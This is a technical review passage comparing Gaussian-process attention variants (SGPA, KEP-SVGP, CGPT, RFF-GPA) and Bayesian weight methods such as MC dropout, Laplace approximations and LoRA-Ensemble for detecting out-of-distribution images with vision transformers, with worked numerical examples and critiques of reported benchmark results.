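SGPA's second version adds $M$ global keys, which the model learns during training and uses for every image. It combines them with the image's own keys using the method from *Orthogonally Decoupled Variational Gaussian Processes* (Salimbeni, Boots and colleagues, 2018). A standard sparse GP uses the same inducing points for the mean and the covariance. Because the covariance requires a matrix inverse, sharing points limits how many the mean can use. The 2018 method uses a small set for the covariance and gives the mean extra points, which add computation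 only linearly in their number.

In SGPA, the global keys form the small set and the image's own keys are the extra points. With the subscript $g$ for the global keys and $a$ for the image's own, the mean and covariance are

$$\mathbf m=K_{qa}\mathbf v_a-K_{qg}K_{gg}^{-1}K_{ga}\mathbf v_a+K_{qg}\mathbf v_g,$$

$$\Sigma=K_{qq}+K_{qg}K_{gg}^{-1}(S_g-K_{gg})K_{gg}^{-1}K_{gq}.$$

The first term of the mean is the kernel attention described above. The second subtracts the part of it that the global keys can represent, and the third replaces that part with a learned global one. For a query that coincides with a global key, the first two terms cancel, so the image's own keys do not affect the mean. Salimbeni and colleagues introduced this subtraction because the two sets of points would otherwise represent overlapping parts of the same function, which makes training harder. They prove that the training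 problem is then convex for a single GP with a suitable likelihood, but the proof does not cover a stack of attention layers.

The matrix $K_{gg}$ is only $M$ by $M$ and is the same for every image, so it needs to be inverted only once per batch. The remaining computation per image grows with $T^2$, as in ordinary attention. Doubling the height and width of the image then multiplies that computation by about 16 instead of 63. Mahfoozi and colleagues still consider quadratic growth impractical for long sequences, and propose an approximation that scales linearly with $T$.

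The global keys also give the variance a fixed reference. For example, if an image has one token, with value 2, and there is one global key, with value 0.5 and $S_g=0.1$, then the token's mean output is $2(1-r^2)+0.5r$ and its variance is $1-0.9r^2$, where $r$ is the token's similarity to the global key.

| Similarity to the global key | Mean output | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
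| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Far from the global key, the variance returns to its prior value of 1, while the mean returns to 2, the output that the image's own keys give by themselves. With an exact GP at the output, the mean would instead go to 0 on distant inputs, bringing the class probabilities close to uniform. In SGPA, the mean attention output can be as large and as decisive on an unfamiliar image as on a familiar one, so any dependable rise in entropy has to come from the variance.

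### From one layer to the predictive entropy

To pass the variance to the next layer, SGPA draws a random sample of each head's output from the Gaussian with mean $\mathbf m$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The layer concatenates the sampled outputs of its heads, projects them, adds the residual and applies the two-layer network. The next layer computes its queries and keys from these sampled tokens, so its mean and variance depend on the earlier draw. After the last layer, the classifier produces one set of class probabilities. Repeating the process gives $S$ sets, and the predictive entropy is the entropy of their average.

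The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the attention outputs vary. The same samples also give the mutual information.

SGPA takes a lot of computation because it samples inside the network and has to run the later layers again for every sample. SNGP avoids this by sampling only at the output.

Training maximises an evidence lower bound like the one for a single sparse GP, but with a KL divergence for each attention layer.

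### Detection results and pre-trained weights

Chen and Li tested SGPA on text, image and graph tasks. They report that it noticeably improved OOD detection, OOD robustness and calibration on ID data, while its accuracy remained competitive.

Most ViTs used in practice start from pre-trained weights, and in the LRFormer experiments, pre-training improved detection more than the choice of attention did. An ordinary pre-trained ViT has separate query and key matrices and normalises its attention weights, so SGPA cannot use its parameters without further training. GAPA avoids this by leaving the trained weights unchanged.

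### Does the variance rise on unfamiliar images?

The case for using SGPA as a detector depends on the tokens of OOD images landing far from the global keys, the resulting variance surviving the later layers, and predictive entropy reflecting that variance. An improvement in detection does not test these premises separately, and it could have another cause. Random noise during training can improve a network, as dropout does, even if the amount of noise is unrelated to how unfamiliar an image is. A useful control would give every token the same variance and check whether AUROC falls.

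Training gives some support to the idea that OOD tokens lie farther from the global keys. Noise in the attention outputs tends to lower the probability of the correct labels, and the variance can fall below its prior value only near a global key. The training objective therefore favors placing global keys close to tokens from the training images, but creates no such pressure to place them near tokens that occur only in other images.

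But the distances are between tokens, not whole images. In the first layer, each token describes one patch, and a patch of sky or grass can look the same in photographs of known and unknown classes. New classes may become distinguishable only in later layers, after attention has combined information from many patches. By then the network may have discarded the relevant differences, because SGPA puts no lower limit on how far its layers can shrink a distance. Each head's projection also discards information. In a ViT-B-sized model, it maps 768 numbers to 64, so at least 704 independent directions of change in a token have no effect on that head's variance. Other heads can pick up some of those changes, but the training objective doesn't require them to do so for features that don't help with classification.

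An RBF kernel depends only on the distance between two tokens, but a symmetric exponential kernel also depends on the length of their vectors. For one-dimensional tokens with the kernel $\kappa(a,b)=e^{ab}$, a global key at 1 and $S_g=0$, the variance at $x$ is $e^{x^2}-e^{2x-1}$. It is 0.63 at $x=0$ and 34.5 at $x=2$, although both points are exactly 1 away from the key. With this kernel, an unfamiliar token with a short vector could have a lower variance than a familiar one with a long vector.

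Results from GPs on convolutional networks are discouraging. Lin and colleagues report that sparse GPs added to deep networks fail to separate ID from OOD inputs, and illustrate this with the scores of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. They attribute the failure to several limitations, including restrictive kernels and a simple Gaussian distribution over a small inducing space. SGPA shares the second limitation. Lin and colleagues are proposing a competing method, and their evidence does not involve attention, but it agrees with the poor results that Chen and colleagues obtained with GPs on ImageNet features.

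Whether the variance survives the later layers depends on its size relative to the signal. The residual connections carry each sampled output forward and every later layer adds noise, so the uncertainty comes from more than one layer. However, layer normalisation divides each token by its overall size. If a coordinate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, rescaling the mean to 1 reduces the standard deviation to 0.1.

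Attention can also average the noise away. If a query is equally similar to 196 patches with similar values, their signals add up to 196 times that of one patch. Independent noise grows only 14 times, the square root of 196, so it is 14 times smaller relative to the signal. SGPA's covariance weakens this effect because tokens that are close together under the kernel can have correlated noise, which does not cancel. Noise in dissimilar patches is more likely to be independent and average out.

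The network could also learn to suppress the noise everywhere if training can adjust the kernel's overall scale. Multiplying the kernel by 0.01 and the values by 100 leaves every mean output unchanged but divides the prior variance by 100, for familiar and unfamiliar tokens alike. The KL divergence discourages this because the part of it that depends on the values becomes 100 times larger. The remaining variance therefore depends on the balance between the KL divergence and the reward for correct labels, neither of which measures how well the model detects OOD images.

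Even if the variance reaches the output, it may barely change the predictive entropy when the prediction is confident, as with SNGP. Suppose an OOD image has mean logits of (4, 0) for two classes, and each logit has an independent variance of 1. Averaging the predictions over many samples gives an entropy of about 0.17 nats, compared with 0.09 without any variance. An ID image with fixed logits of (1, 0) has an entropy of 0.58, so predictive entropy would wrongly rank it as more likely to be OOD. Mutual information would rank the two correctly, at about 0.03 for the OOD image and 0 for the ID image.

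A small number of samples also gives only a rough estimate of how the variance affects the prediction. If 5% of possible samples would change the predicted class, a set of ten includes none of them about 60% of the time. The image's score then does not reflect that disagreement, even though the attention layers produced it.

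## Asymmetric and faster Gaussian process attention

SGPA uses the same projection for queries and keys, and its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, even with global keys. Later designs relax one or both restrictions. KEP-SVGP builds two symmetric kernels from one asymmetric attention matrix. The Correlated Gaussian Process Transformer (CGPT) links queries and keys through a latent function. Random-feature attention replaces the table of similarities with a short list of features per token. Each design also changes what a token's variance measures, and this change matters more for detection than speed does.

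### Two symmetric kernels from one attention matrix

KEP-SVGP stands for kernel-eigen pair sparse variational Gaussian processes. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes*, start from the ordinary attention matrix $A$, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. This matrix is not symmetric, so it cannot be a covariance, but the singular value decomposition applies to any matrix. It finds pairs of vectors that $A$ maps onto each other:

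$$AH_r=H_e\Lambda,\qquad A^\top H_e=H_r\Lambda.$$

The columns of $H_e$ and $H_r$ are the left and right singular vectors, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the $s$ largest singular values. Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$(AA^\top)H_e=H_e\Lambda^2,\qquad (A^\top A)H_r=H_r\Lambda^2.$$

Both $AA^\top$ and $A^\top A$ are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, so each can serve as the covariance of a GP. Two tokens are similar under $AA^\top$ if they attend to the same tokens, and under $A^\top A$ if the same tokens attend to them.

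The two-token example from the previous section, with queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) and keys (0, 0) and (1, 0), shows the construction in numbers. Without the scaling factor, softmax gives

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.27&0.73\\0.50&0.50\end{pmatrix},\quad
AA^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.61&0.50\\0.50&0.50\end{pmatrix},\quad
A^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}0.32&0.45\\0.45&0.78\end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetric matrices differ, but both have eigenvalues of about 1.06 and 0.05, the squares of the singular values 1.03 and 0.22.

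Chen, Tao and colleagues say that the pair of kernels fully characterises the asymmetric matrix. This is true only if the pairing between left and right singular vectors is kept. For example, two tokens that each attend only to themselves have a different attention matrix from two tokens that each attend only to the other, but $AA^\top$ and $A^\top A$ equal the identity matrix in both cases.

### Mean, variance and cost in KEP-SVGP

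A sparse GP normally summarises its function by its values at inducing points, but KEP-SVGP uses the function's projections onto the singular vectors. The prior covariance of these projections is diagonal, so inverting it takes $s$ reciprocals, whereas inverting a general $s$ by $s$ matrix takes on the order of $s^3$ operations.

The model doesn't decompose an attention matrix for every image. It learns weights $W_e$ and $W_r$ and computes the projections of each token directly from feature maps $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ of its query and key:

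$$e(x)=W_e^\top\phi_q(x),\qquad r(x)=W_r^\top\phi_k(x).$$

At the solution of the decomposition, $e(x)$ also equals an attention-weighted sum, with the right singular vectors in place of the learned value vectors of ordinary attention.

With one row of $E$ per token, the GP on the query side has

$$\text{mean}=E\Lambda^{-1}\mathbf m_u,\qquad \text{covariance}=E\Lambda^{-1}S_u\Lambda^{-1}E^\top,$$

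where training adjusts $\mathbf m_u$ and $S_u$. The GP on the key side uses $r(x)$ in the same way. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* describes the outputs of these GPs as models of the left and right eigenspaces. The layer samples from both GPs, adds or concatenates the samples, and projects the result to the size that the next layer expects.

Most of the saving comes from avoiding the table of similarities. With 197 tokens, each head of an ordinary ViT computes 38,809 similarities. If $s$ were 10, KEP-SVGP would compute 3,940 projection values. Doubling the image's height and width would raise these counts to 616,225 and 15,700, because the number of similarities grows with the square of the number of tokens, while the number of projection values grows linearly. The faster inverse would make little difference with $s$ at 10, since $s^3$ would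 be only 1,000.

An auxiliary loss pushes the learned projections towards the singular vectors:

$$\Big[-\tfrac12\sum_i e_i^\top\Lambda^{-1}e_i-\tfrac12\sum_j r_j^\top\Lambda^{-1}r_j+\mathrm{Tr}(W_e^\top W_r)\Big]^2.$$

A true solution of the decomposition makes this auxiliary loss zero, but so does setting all the weights to zero or multiplying any solution by a constant. The model optimises this loss together with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), whose reward for correct labels discourages the all-zero solution. Even so, a small auxiliary loss does not prove that the network has found the singular vectors.

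Chen, Tao and colleagues report excellent performance on ID, shifted and OOD benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy.

### The missing part of the variance

The covariance above omits the part of the prior variance that lies outside the top $s$ directions, which a full sparse GP would include. Chen, Tao and colleagues drop this term because attention matrices are close to low rank, which makes it small, and they check the approximation numerically.

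But the missing part may be the most useful for detection. Suppose two tokens each have a prior variance of 1, and training has reduced the variance in the top directions to a tenth of its prior value. The familiar token has 95% of its prior variance in those directions, and the unfamiliar token has 10%.

| Token | Prior variance inside the top directions | Full posterior variance | Variance without the missing part |
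|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.095 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.10 | 0.910 | 0.010 |

The full variance ranks the tokens correctly, but the shortened one reverses their order. An approximation that is accurate on average over training images can therefore fail on the inputs that a detector has to find. How often this happens in a trained ViT has to be measured.

Some unfamiliar tokens would still get a high variance. If $S_u$ is diagonal with entries $S_m$, the variance of a token is

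$$\sum_{m=1}^{s}\frac{e_m(x)^2}{\lambda_m^2}\,S_m.$$

Dividing by $\lambda_m^2$ gives extra weight to directions with small singular values, much as the Mahalanobis distance does for directions in which training features vary little. A token with an unusually large projection in such a direction gets a large variance.

However, its mean output grows as well. Doubling all of a token's projections doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the noise stays the same size relative to the signal. Because layer normalisation later rescales each token, only this relative size affects the class probabilities. In a GP with an RBF kernel, by contrast, the mean shrinks towards zero on distant inputs while the variance rises to its prior value.

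### Queries and keys linked by a latent function

Bui and colleagues introduced correlated GP attention in 2024. It keeps a symmetric kernel but allows asymmetric attention, because the kernel compares points that come from different projections. Each token's query and key are separate locations in one space, so token A's query can be close to token B's key while B's query is far from A's key. If A's query and B's key both lie at 0, their RBF similarity is 1. If B's query lies at 3 and A's key at 5, their similarity is only 0.14.

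Mahfoozi and colleagues describe the query and key functions as transformations of one latent "canonical" GP. The mean output follows from applying GP regression twice. For one output dimension, let $\mathbf v$ hold the tokens' values, and treat them as noisy observations of the latent function at the keys. The regression formula then estimates that function at a set of canonical inputs $O$:

$$\hat{\mathbf g}_o=K_{ok}(K_{kk}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf v.$$

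Applying the formula again, with these estimates as the observations, predicts the function at the queries:

$$\mathbf m=K_{qo}(K_{oo}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{ok}(K_{kk}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf v.$$

Suppose there is one token, $\sigma^2=0.1$, and the query and key have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the canonical input. The output is the value multiplied by $0.9\times0.5/1.1^2$, or about 0.37. If either similarity is zero, the output is zero, however close the query and key are to each other.

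A single regression from keys to queries in the shared space already allows separate projections, so asymmetry alone would not require the intermediate step. For $T$ tokens, the second step adds another $T \times T$ matrix to invert, so the exact method requires even more computation than the first version of SGPA. Bui and colleagues therefore also developed SCGPT, a sparse version that uses a small set of inducing inputs.

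Separate projections remove one obstacle to using a pre-trained ViT. But as with SGPA, the output formula has no softmax, so the network would still need further training.

### Seven best results in sixteen cases

Bui and colleagues tested SCGPT as a detector with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. The OOD datasets were Textures, two versions of the LSUN scene photographs, and crops from Tiny ImageNet. They used four detectors and four metrics, and SCGPT performed best in 7 of 16 cases.

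SCGPT was best in seven of the 16 cases, which suggests that it is competitive but does not show that correlated attention generally improves detection. The strength of this evidence also depends on how many models were compared. If four equally good models competed in 16 independent cases, each would win four on average, and a given model would win seven or more about 8% of the time.

The cases are not independent either, because AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 all depend on the same ranking of images, so a model that leads on one often leads on the others. If the 16 cases amounted to four independent ones, a model no better than its three rivals would win at least two of them 26% of the time.

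A count of wins, like an average rank, does not show the size of each lead. The differences and their spread over several training runs would be better evidence. The choice of datasets also limits the result. CIFAR-100, the usual near-OOD test set for CIFAR-10, is missing, and resizing artefacts can make some versions of LSUN easier to detect.

### From a large inverse to a small one

Mahfoozi and colleagues reduce the cost of GP attention with random Fourier features, the method that SNGP uses in its output layer. Their basic design, RFF-GPA, performs one GP regression from keys to queries:

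$$\mathbf m=K_{qk}(K_{kk}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mathbf v,$$

$$\Sigma=K_{qq}-K_{qk}(K_{kk}+\sigma^2I)^{-1}K_{kq}.$$

SGPA's mean is $K_{qk}\mathbf v$, without the inverse, because SGPA treats the value vectors as coefficients. RFF-GPA treats them as observations, which changes how tokens mix. Suppose two tokens have a similarity of 0.5 and values of 1 and 0, and each token's query equals its key. SGPA's kernel attention without global keys outputs 1 and 0.5. RFF-GPA with $\sigma^2=0.1$ outputs 0.89 and 0.05, so each token mostly keeps its own value. With $\sigma^2=1$, it outputs 0.47 and 0.13. The noise level therefore affects how much information passes between tokens.

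To avoid inverting a $T$ by $T$ matrix, RFF-GPA gives each token a vector $\phi$ of $M$ features. Half are cosines and half are sines of random projections of the token. If $\Phi_k$ holds the feature vectors of the keys, then $K_{kk}\approx\Phi_k\Phi_k^\top$. This approximation has a rank of at most $M$, and the Woodbury identity exploits that:

$$(\Phi_k\Phi_k^\top+\sigma^2I)^{-1}=\frac1{\sigma^2}I-\frac1{\sigma^4}\Phi_k\Big(I+\frac1{\sigma^2}\Phi_k^\top\Phi_k\Big)^{-1}\Phi_k^\top.$$

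The matrix to invert on the left has $T$ rows, and the one on the right has only $M$. Substituting the identity into the formulas for the mean and covariance simplifies them to

$$\mathbf m\approx\Phi_q(\Phi_k^\top\Phi_k+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\Phi_k^\top\mathbf v,$$

$$\Sigma\approx\sigma^2\,\Phi_q(\Phi_k^\top\Phi_k+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\Phi_q^\top.$$

These are the formulas for Bayesian linear regression on $M$ features. Building $\Phi_k^\top\Phi_k$ takes on the order of $TM^2$ operations, which grows linearly with the number of tokens. With $M=64$ and 197 tokens, this is about 0.8 million operations, compared with 7.6 million for the full inverse. With 785 tokens, the figures are 3.2 million and 484 million. RFF-GPA computes only the diagonal of $\Sigma$ and draws independent noise for each token, so unlike SGPA, it discards the correlations between similar tokens.

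A small $M$ makes the kernel approximation less accurate. With 32 random frequencies, the estimated similarity of two very different tokens is typically off by about 0.12, whereas with SNGP's 1,024 features the error is about 0.03. RFF-GPA also draws new frequencies for each sampled prediction, so part of the disagreement between samples comes from the random features, for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

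Mahfoozi and colleagues measured speed on a single attention layer with synthetic inputs and batches of 16. On a 24 GB graphics card, the sparse correlated method ran out of memory beyond 512 tokens and SGPA beyond 1,024, while the random-feature methods ran at every length up to 4,096. The benefit of random features depends on image resolution. A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens at its usual resolution, which every method can handle. Doubling the height and width raises this to 785.

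The speed test used $M=32$, while the accuracy and calibration experiments used $M=64$. The step that scales as $TM^2$ would take about four times as many operations at $M=64$. The number of operations would still grow linearly with the number of tokens, but the measured times are not for the models whose accuracy the paper reports.

### When the reference is the image itself

RFF-GPA's variance shares a weakness with the first version of SGPA as a detection score, because its only reference points are the keys of the image being classified. Queries and keys are also the same, so every token is its own training example for the Gaussian process. The formula for $\Sigma$ then keeps the variance of every token below $\sigma^2$, no matter how much the image differs from the transformer's training data.

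Within that limit, the variance measures how much a token differs from the others in the same image. If $n$ tokens are identical to each other but unlike all the rest, the exact kernel gives each a variance of $\sigma^2/(n+\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2=0.1$, that is 0.091 for a token that occurs once, 0.0099 for one of ten copies, and 0.0005 for one of 196. A plain black background like MNIST's would have very low variance, lower than that of a cluttered photograph from a familiar class. Position embeddings make real tokens less alike than this, but uniform regions would still tend to have lower variance.

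An experiment with local noise fits this interpretation. Mahfoozi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a CIFAR-10 image of a bird, placing it on the bird in one test and in the background in another. The variance rose mainly around the noisy patches, and the predicted class did not change. This shows that the variance responds to local changes, but not that the model compares patches with its training data, because a noisy patch also differs from its neighbours. A test on a smooth image from an unknown class would distinguish a response to unfamiliar patches from a response to differences between neighbouring patches.

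As in SGPA, training could make the noise negligible by enlarging the values and shrinking the next projection correspondingly. SGPA's KL divergence discourages this, but the objective that Mahfoozi and colleagues give for RFF-GPA contains only the expected log probability of the labels, so it does not penalize such rescaling.

RFF-CGP, the correlated version, applies random features to both regressions in Bui and colleagues' method. Its variance depends on the canonical inputs:

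$$\mathrm{diag}(\Sigma)=\sigma^2\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\Phi_q(\Phi_o^\top\Phi_o+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\Phi_q^\top\big).$$

With one canonical input and $\sigma^2=0.1$, a query at the same location has a variance of 0.09 and a very distant one has a variance of 1. The variance increases with distance, as distance awareness requires, provided the canonical inputs are the same for all images. If they come from the test image, the image is again compared with itself.

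The formula also leaves out the uncertainty of the first regression and covers only the second, from the canonical inputs to the queries. If all the keys are far from the canonical input, the values give no information about the latent function there. A query at that input should then have a variance of 1 under the full model, but the formula gives 0.09.

### How the designs compare

In the table, $T$ is the number of tokens and $M$ the number of random features.

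| Method | Kernel | Growth in cost | What determines a token's variance | OOD detection tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEP-SVGP | Two symmetric kernels from an asymmetric one | $T$ | Its projections onto $s$ learned directions | OOD benchmarks, with strong results reported |
| CGPT | Symmetric kernel, separate projections | $T^3$ | Distance from the canonical inputs | See sparse version |
| SCGPT | As CGPT, with inducing inputs | $T^2$ | As CGPT, approximated through inducing inputs | Four detectors on Textures, two LSUN versions and Tiny ImageNet crops |
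| RFF-GPA | Symmetric kernel, shared projection | $TM^2$ | Similarity to other tokens in the image | None |
| RFF-CGP | As CGPT, with random features | $TM^2$ | Distance from the canonical inputs | None |

Mahfoozi and colleagues report no AUROC or AUPR for OOD detection in the main text or appendices. Their out-of-distribution experiment tests robustness on CIFAR-10-C, which consists of corrupted CIFAR-10 images with their original labels. A detection test would have needed little extra work, because they trained models on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images are the same size. With ten sampled predictions per image, as in their existing setup, they could have computed predictive entropy or mutual information for each model on the other dataset.

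Their accuracy results do help show whether asymmetry is useful, because every method used the same small ViT, with five layers and vectors of length 128.

| Attention or output layer | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 88.9% | 71.5% | 90.9% |
| SNGP output layer | 90.3% | 72.7% | 91.3% |
| SGPA | 88.8% | 66.5% | 85.1% |
| RFF-CGP (separate projections) | 90.2% | 73.7% | 91.0% |
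| RFF-GPA (shared projection) | 91.5% | 75.9% | 91.5% |

RFF-GPA, which uses a shared projection, was more accurate than RFF-CGP on all three image datasets, by 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On text, RFF-CGP led by 1.5 points on one dataset and 0.1 on another, and trailed by 3.1 on a third. These results suggest that sharing the projection is not a serious handicap, but they do not isolate its effect because the methods also perform different numbers of regressions. They are consistent with the small differences that Tsai and colleagues found in language models.

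SGPA's accuracy was five points below that of ordinary attention on CIFAR-10 and nearly six points below on SVHN, although Chen and Li had found it competitive. RFF-GPA also has a shared projection, so this constraint alone does not explain the gap. The difference could come from the inducing points, the way the values enter the output, or how well each method suits a single training recipe. Mahfoozi and colleagues did not include KEP-SVGP in the comparison and tested the sparse correlated method only for speed, so their results do not show which of the two approaches that scale linearly is more accurate, or how much accuracy the random features lose relative to the correlated GP they approximate.

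## Distributions over weights, and ensembles

An ordinary ViT can express uncertainty without a Gaussian process through Bayesian model averaging, which averages predictions over several sets of weights drawn from the posterior. The usual argument for detecting OOD images this way is that a large network can represent many functions that fit the training data about equally well. The data constrain these functions near the training images but much less elsewhere, so their predictions can differ on unfamiliar images, which raises predictive entropy and mutual information. Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *LoRA-Ensemble* to explain why the spread of an ensemble's predictions measures epistemic uncertainty.

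Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a ViT's weights. The Base model has about 86 million weights, so a full covariance matrix for them would have more than $7\times10^{15}$ entries. The common substitutes are mean-field variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout, the last-layer Laplace approximation and deep ensembles.

### Mean-field variational inference

Mean-field inference gives each weight its own Gaussian, independent of all the others:

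$$q(\theta)=\prod_j\mathcal N(\theta_j;\,\mu_j,\sigma_j^2).$$

Training adjusts the mean and variance of each weight to maximise an evidence lower bound. The method stores two numbers per weight and needs $S$ forward passes per image to average the predictions of $S$ sampled sets of weights.

The KL divergence in the bound, between $q(\theta)$ and the prior, can cause underfitting because it adds up over all the weights. On CIFAR-10, perfect predictions improve on uniform guessing by $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats per image, for a total of 115,000 nats over 50,000 images. Divided among 86 million weights, that is 0.0013 nats each. If fitting the labels requires a larger average KL divergence per weight than this, the KL term outweighs the gain in log-likelihood. The bound then favours leaving most weights at the prior, where they contribute little to the prediction. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues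 (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, list this problem, known as over-pruning, among the reported failures of early mean-field methods, which struggled to scale to modern architectures.

Newer optimisers have weakened the objection. IVON learns a mean-field Gaussian over the weights with about as much compute as AdamW, a standard optimiser for transformers. Wieczorek and colleagues used it to fine-tune a ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, and accuracy was 87.2% with the mean weights alone and 87.5% with four weight samples. They also propose passing a mean and a variance through every layer to avoid sampling, but leave OOD detection to future work.

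The independence assumption may be a bigger problem for detection than underfitting. Consider a model with output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, a standard normal prior on the weights, and 50 training inputs, all at (1, 1), with noise of variance 1. These data determine the sum of the weights closely but give no information about their difference.

| Input | Variance under the exact posterior | Variance under mean-field inference |
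|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), familiar | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| (1, −1), unfamiliar | 2.00 | 0.04 |

The exact posterior has about 100 times more variance at the unfamiliar input than at the familiar one. The mean-field posterior has the same variance at both, because independent weights can keep their sum nearly fixed only if each varies little. A mean-field model could therefore be well calibrated on familiar images and still be poor at detecting unfamiliar ones.

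### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets a random share $p$ of a layer's activations to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout also does this at test time, running the image through the network $S$ times with different random choices and averaging the results. Gal and Ghahramani interpreted the procedure as approximate Bayesian inference, with a posterior in which groups of weights are randomly either zero or at their (rescaled) trained values. A network that already uses dropout needs no extra training or memory for weights, only the $S$ passes.

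For a single output $\sum_i w_ih_i$ with dropout on the activations $h_i$, the variance is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2h_i^2.$$

The training images affect this expression only through the learned weights and features. The expression has no term for how many training images resemble the test image, so an unfamiliar image that activates few features can get a lower variance than a familiar one.

MC dropout greatly improved the Wide ResNet in the SNGP experiments, but two studies of pre-trained ViTs found no gain in detection. Mühlematter and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-100. With MC dropout, its AUROC was 56.6% against CIFAR-10 and 52.3% against SVHN, compared with 75.6% and 76.4% for a single ordinary network. These near-chance AUROCs may be specific to their implementation, since the values varied by more than 10 points between runs while accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 77%. *Ensembling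 Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller loss with ViT-B/16, about 0.7 points of AUROC with either ImageNet or CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset.

### Last-layer Laplace approximation

The last-layer Laplace approximation keeps all weights of an ordinary network fixed except those in the classification head, where it applies the method SNGP uses for its output weights. In a ViT, SNGP's formulas give the variance of each logit, with the final class token $h$ replacing the random features $\Phi(h)$.

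Fitting takes one pass through the training data and, in this version, requires inverting a 768 by 768 matrix for each class. A joint covariance for all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 would have 5.9 billion entries. At test time, the image goes through the network only once, as with SNGP, so this method needs the least computation of the four.

Its main weakness is feature collapse, because every sampled head receives the same class token and nothing makes the network preserve distances. Without the random features, its kernel is also a dot product rather than an RBF, so the variance can be low for any token that is a combination of well-covered training tokens, even if no training image lies near it.

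Gabetni and colleagues tested BayesVLM, which applies a Laplace approximation to the last layers of CLIP. With ImageNet as the ID dataset, it raised AUROC from 70.8% to 71.8% and AUPR from 37.7% to 39.1%. It did not change the model's accuracy.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture, trained separately with different random starting weights and data orders. At test time, each network processes the image and the ensemble averages their class probabilities. The method has no explicit formula for the posterior and treats each trained network as one sample from it. The networks usually converge to different solutions. Training time, memory use and test time grow in proportion to the number of networks.

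Pre-training makes ensembles of ViTs especially compute-intensive. Mühlematter and colleagues reduced the compute needed by starting all 16 members from the same pre-trained weights and fine-tuning every weight in each. Compared with a single network, the ensemble raised AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 75.6% to 79.0% but lowered it against SVHN from 76.4% to 74.8%. In such an ensemble on a skin lesion dataset, they found that the members had stayed close to their shared starting weights and so were less diverse than intended.

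Separate pre-training did not help much either. Gabetni and colleagues pre-trained three ViT-B/16 models independently on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset before fine-tuning them. Average AUROC rose from 84.4% for a single model to 85.5% for the ensemble with ImageNet as the ID dataset, and from 85.5% to 86.1% with CIFAR-100, but the ensemble took nearly three times as long to run.

### LoRA-Ensemble

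LoRA-Ensemble is a cheaper ensemble for pre-trained transformers. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it. Member $i$ of the ensemble uses

$$W_i=W_0+B_iA_i,$$

where $B_i$ has only $r$ columns and $A_i$ only $r$ rows. Each member has its own corrections to the query, key, value and output matrices in every attention layer, with different random starting values. All members share the rest of the pre-trained network.

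In a Base-sized ViT, one of these matrices has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. With $r=8$, the value used for CIFAR-100, a correction has 12,288. Sixteen members need about 9.4 million extra weights, whereas sixteen full copies would have almost 1.4 billion. Mühlematter and colleagues report that their method has about 14 times fewer parameters than a full ensemble, uses 9 times less memory at test time and runs more than 5 times as fast when processing one image at a time. The amount of computation remains similar because every member still processes the image separately.

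They trained on CIFAR-100 and used maximum softmax probability as the detection score. The table gives percentages.

| Model | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: AUPR | SVHN: AUROC | SVHN: AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ViT | 75.6 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 86.8 |
| Single ViT with LoRA | 80.0 | 78.0 | 85.9 | 93.1 |
| MC dropout | 56.6 | 55.6 | 52.3 | 74.5 |
| Full ensemble of 16 | 79.0 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 86.6 |
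| LoRA-Ensemble of 16 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 89.9 | 95.2 |

LoRA-Ensemble did best on every measure, but most of its advantage over the single ViT comes from LoRA. Against CIFAR-10, LoRA alone raises AUROC by 4.4 points, and the other 15 ensemble members add 2.1. Against SVHN, LoRA alone adds 9.5 points and the other members add 4.0. The comparison with the full ensemble therefore reflects both a better fine-tuning method and a different kind of ensemble.

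The paper also quotes results from an earlier publication for Split-Ensemble, another OOD detection method, which had an AUROC of 81.2% and an AUPR of 69.9% on SVHN. With SVHN as the positive class and the full test sets, that AUROC implies an AUPR of at least 78%. The quoted AUPR must therefore use a different positive class or mix of images, so it is not comparable with the other AUPRs.

The single ViT also had an accuracy of only 76.6% on CIFAR-100, so the large gain in the original experiment may depend on a weak starting model. Gabetni and colleagues started from a ViT-B/16 that reached 92.2%, and a LoRA ensemble hardly changed detection. Average AUROC was 85.5% for the single model and 85.8% for the ensemble, and with ImageNet as the ID dataset it fell from 84.4% to 84.2%. But their ensembles had 3 members instead of 16, and they averaged over more OOD datasets, so these differences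 could also explain the contrast.

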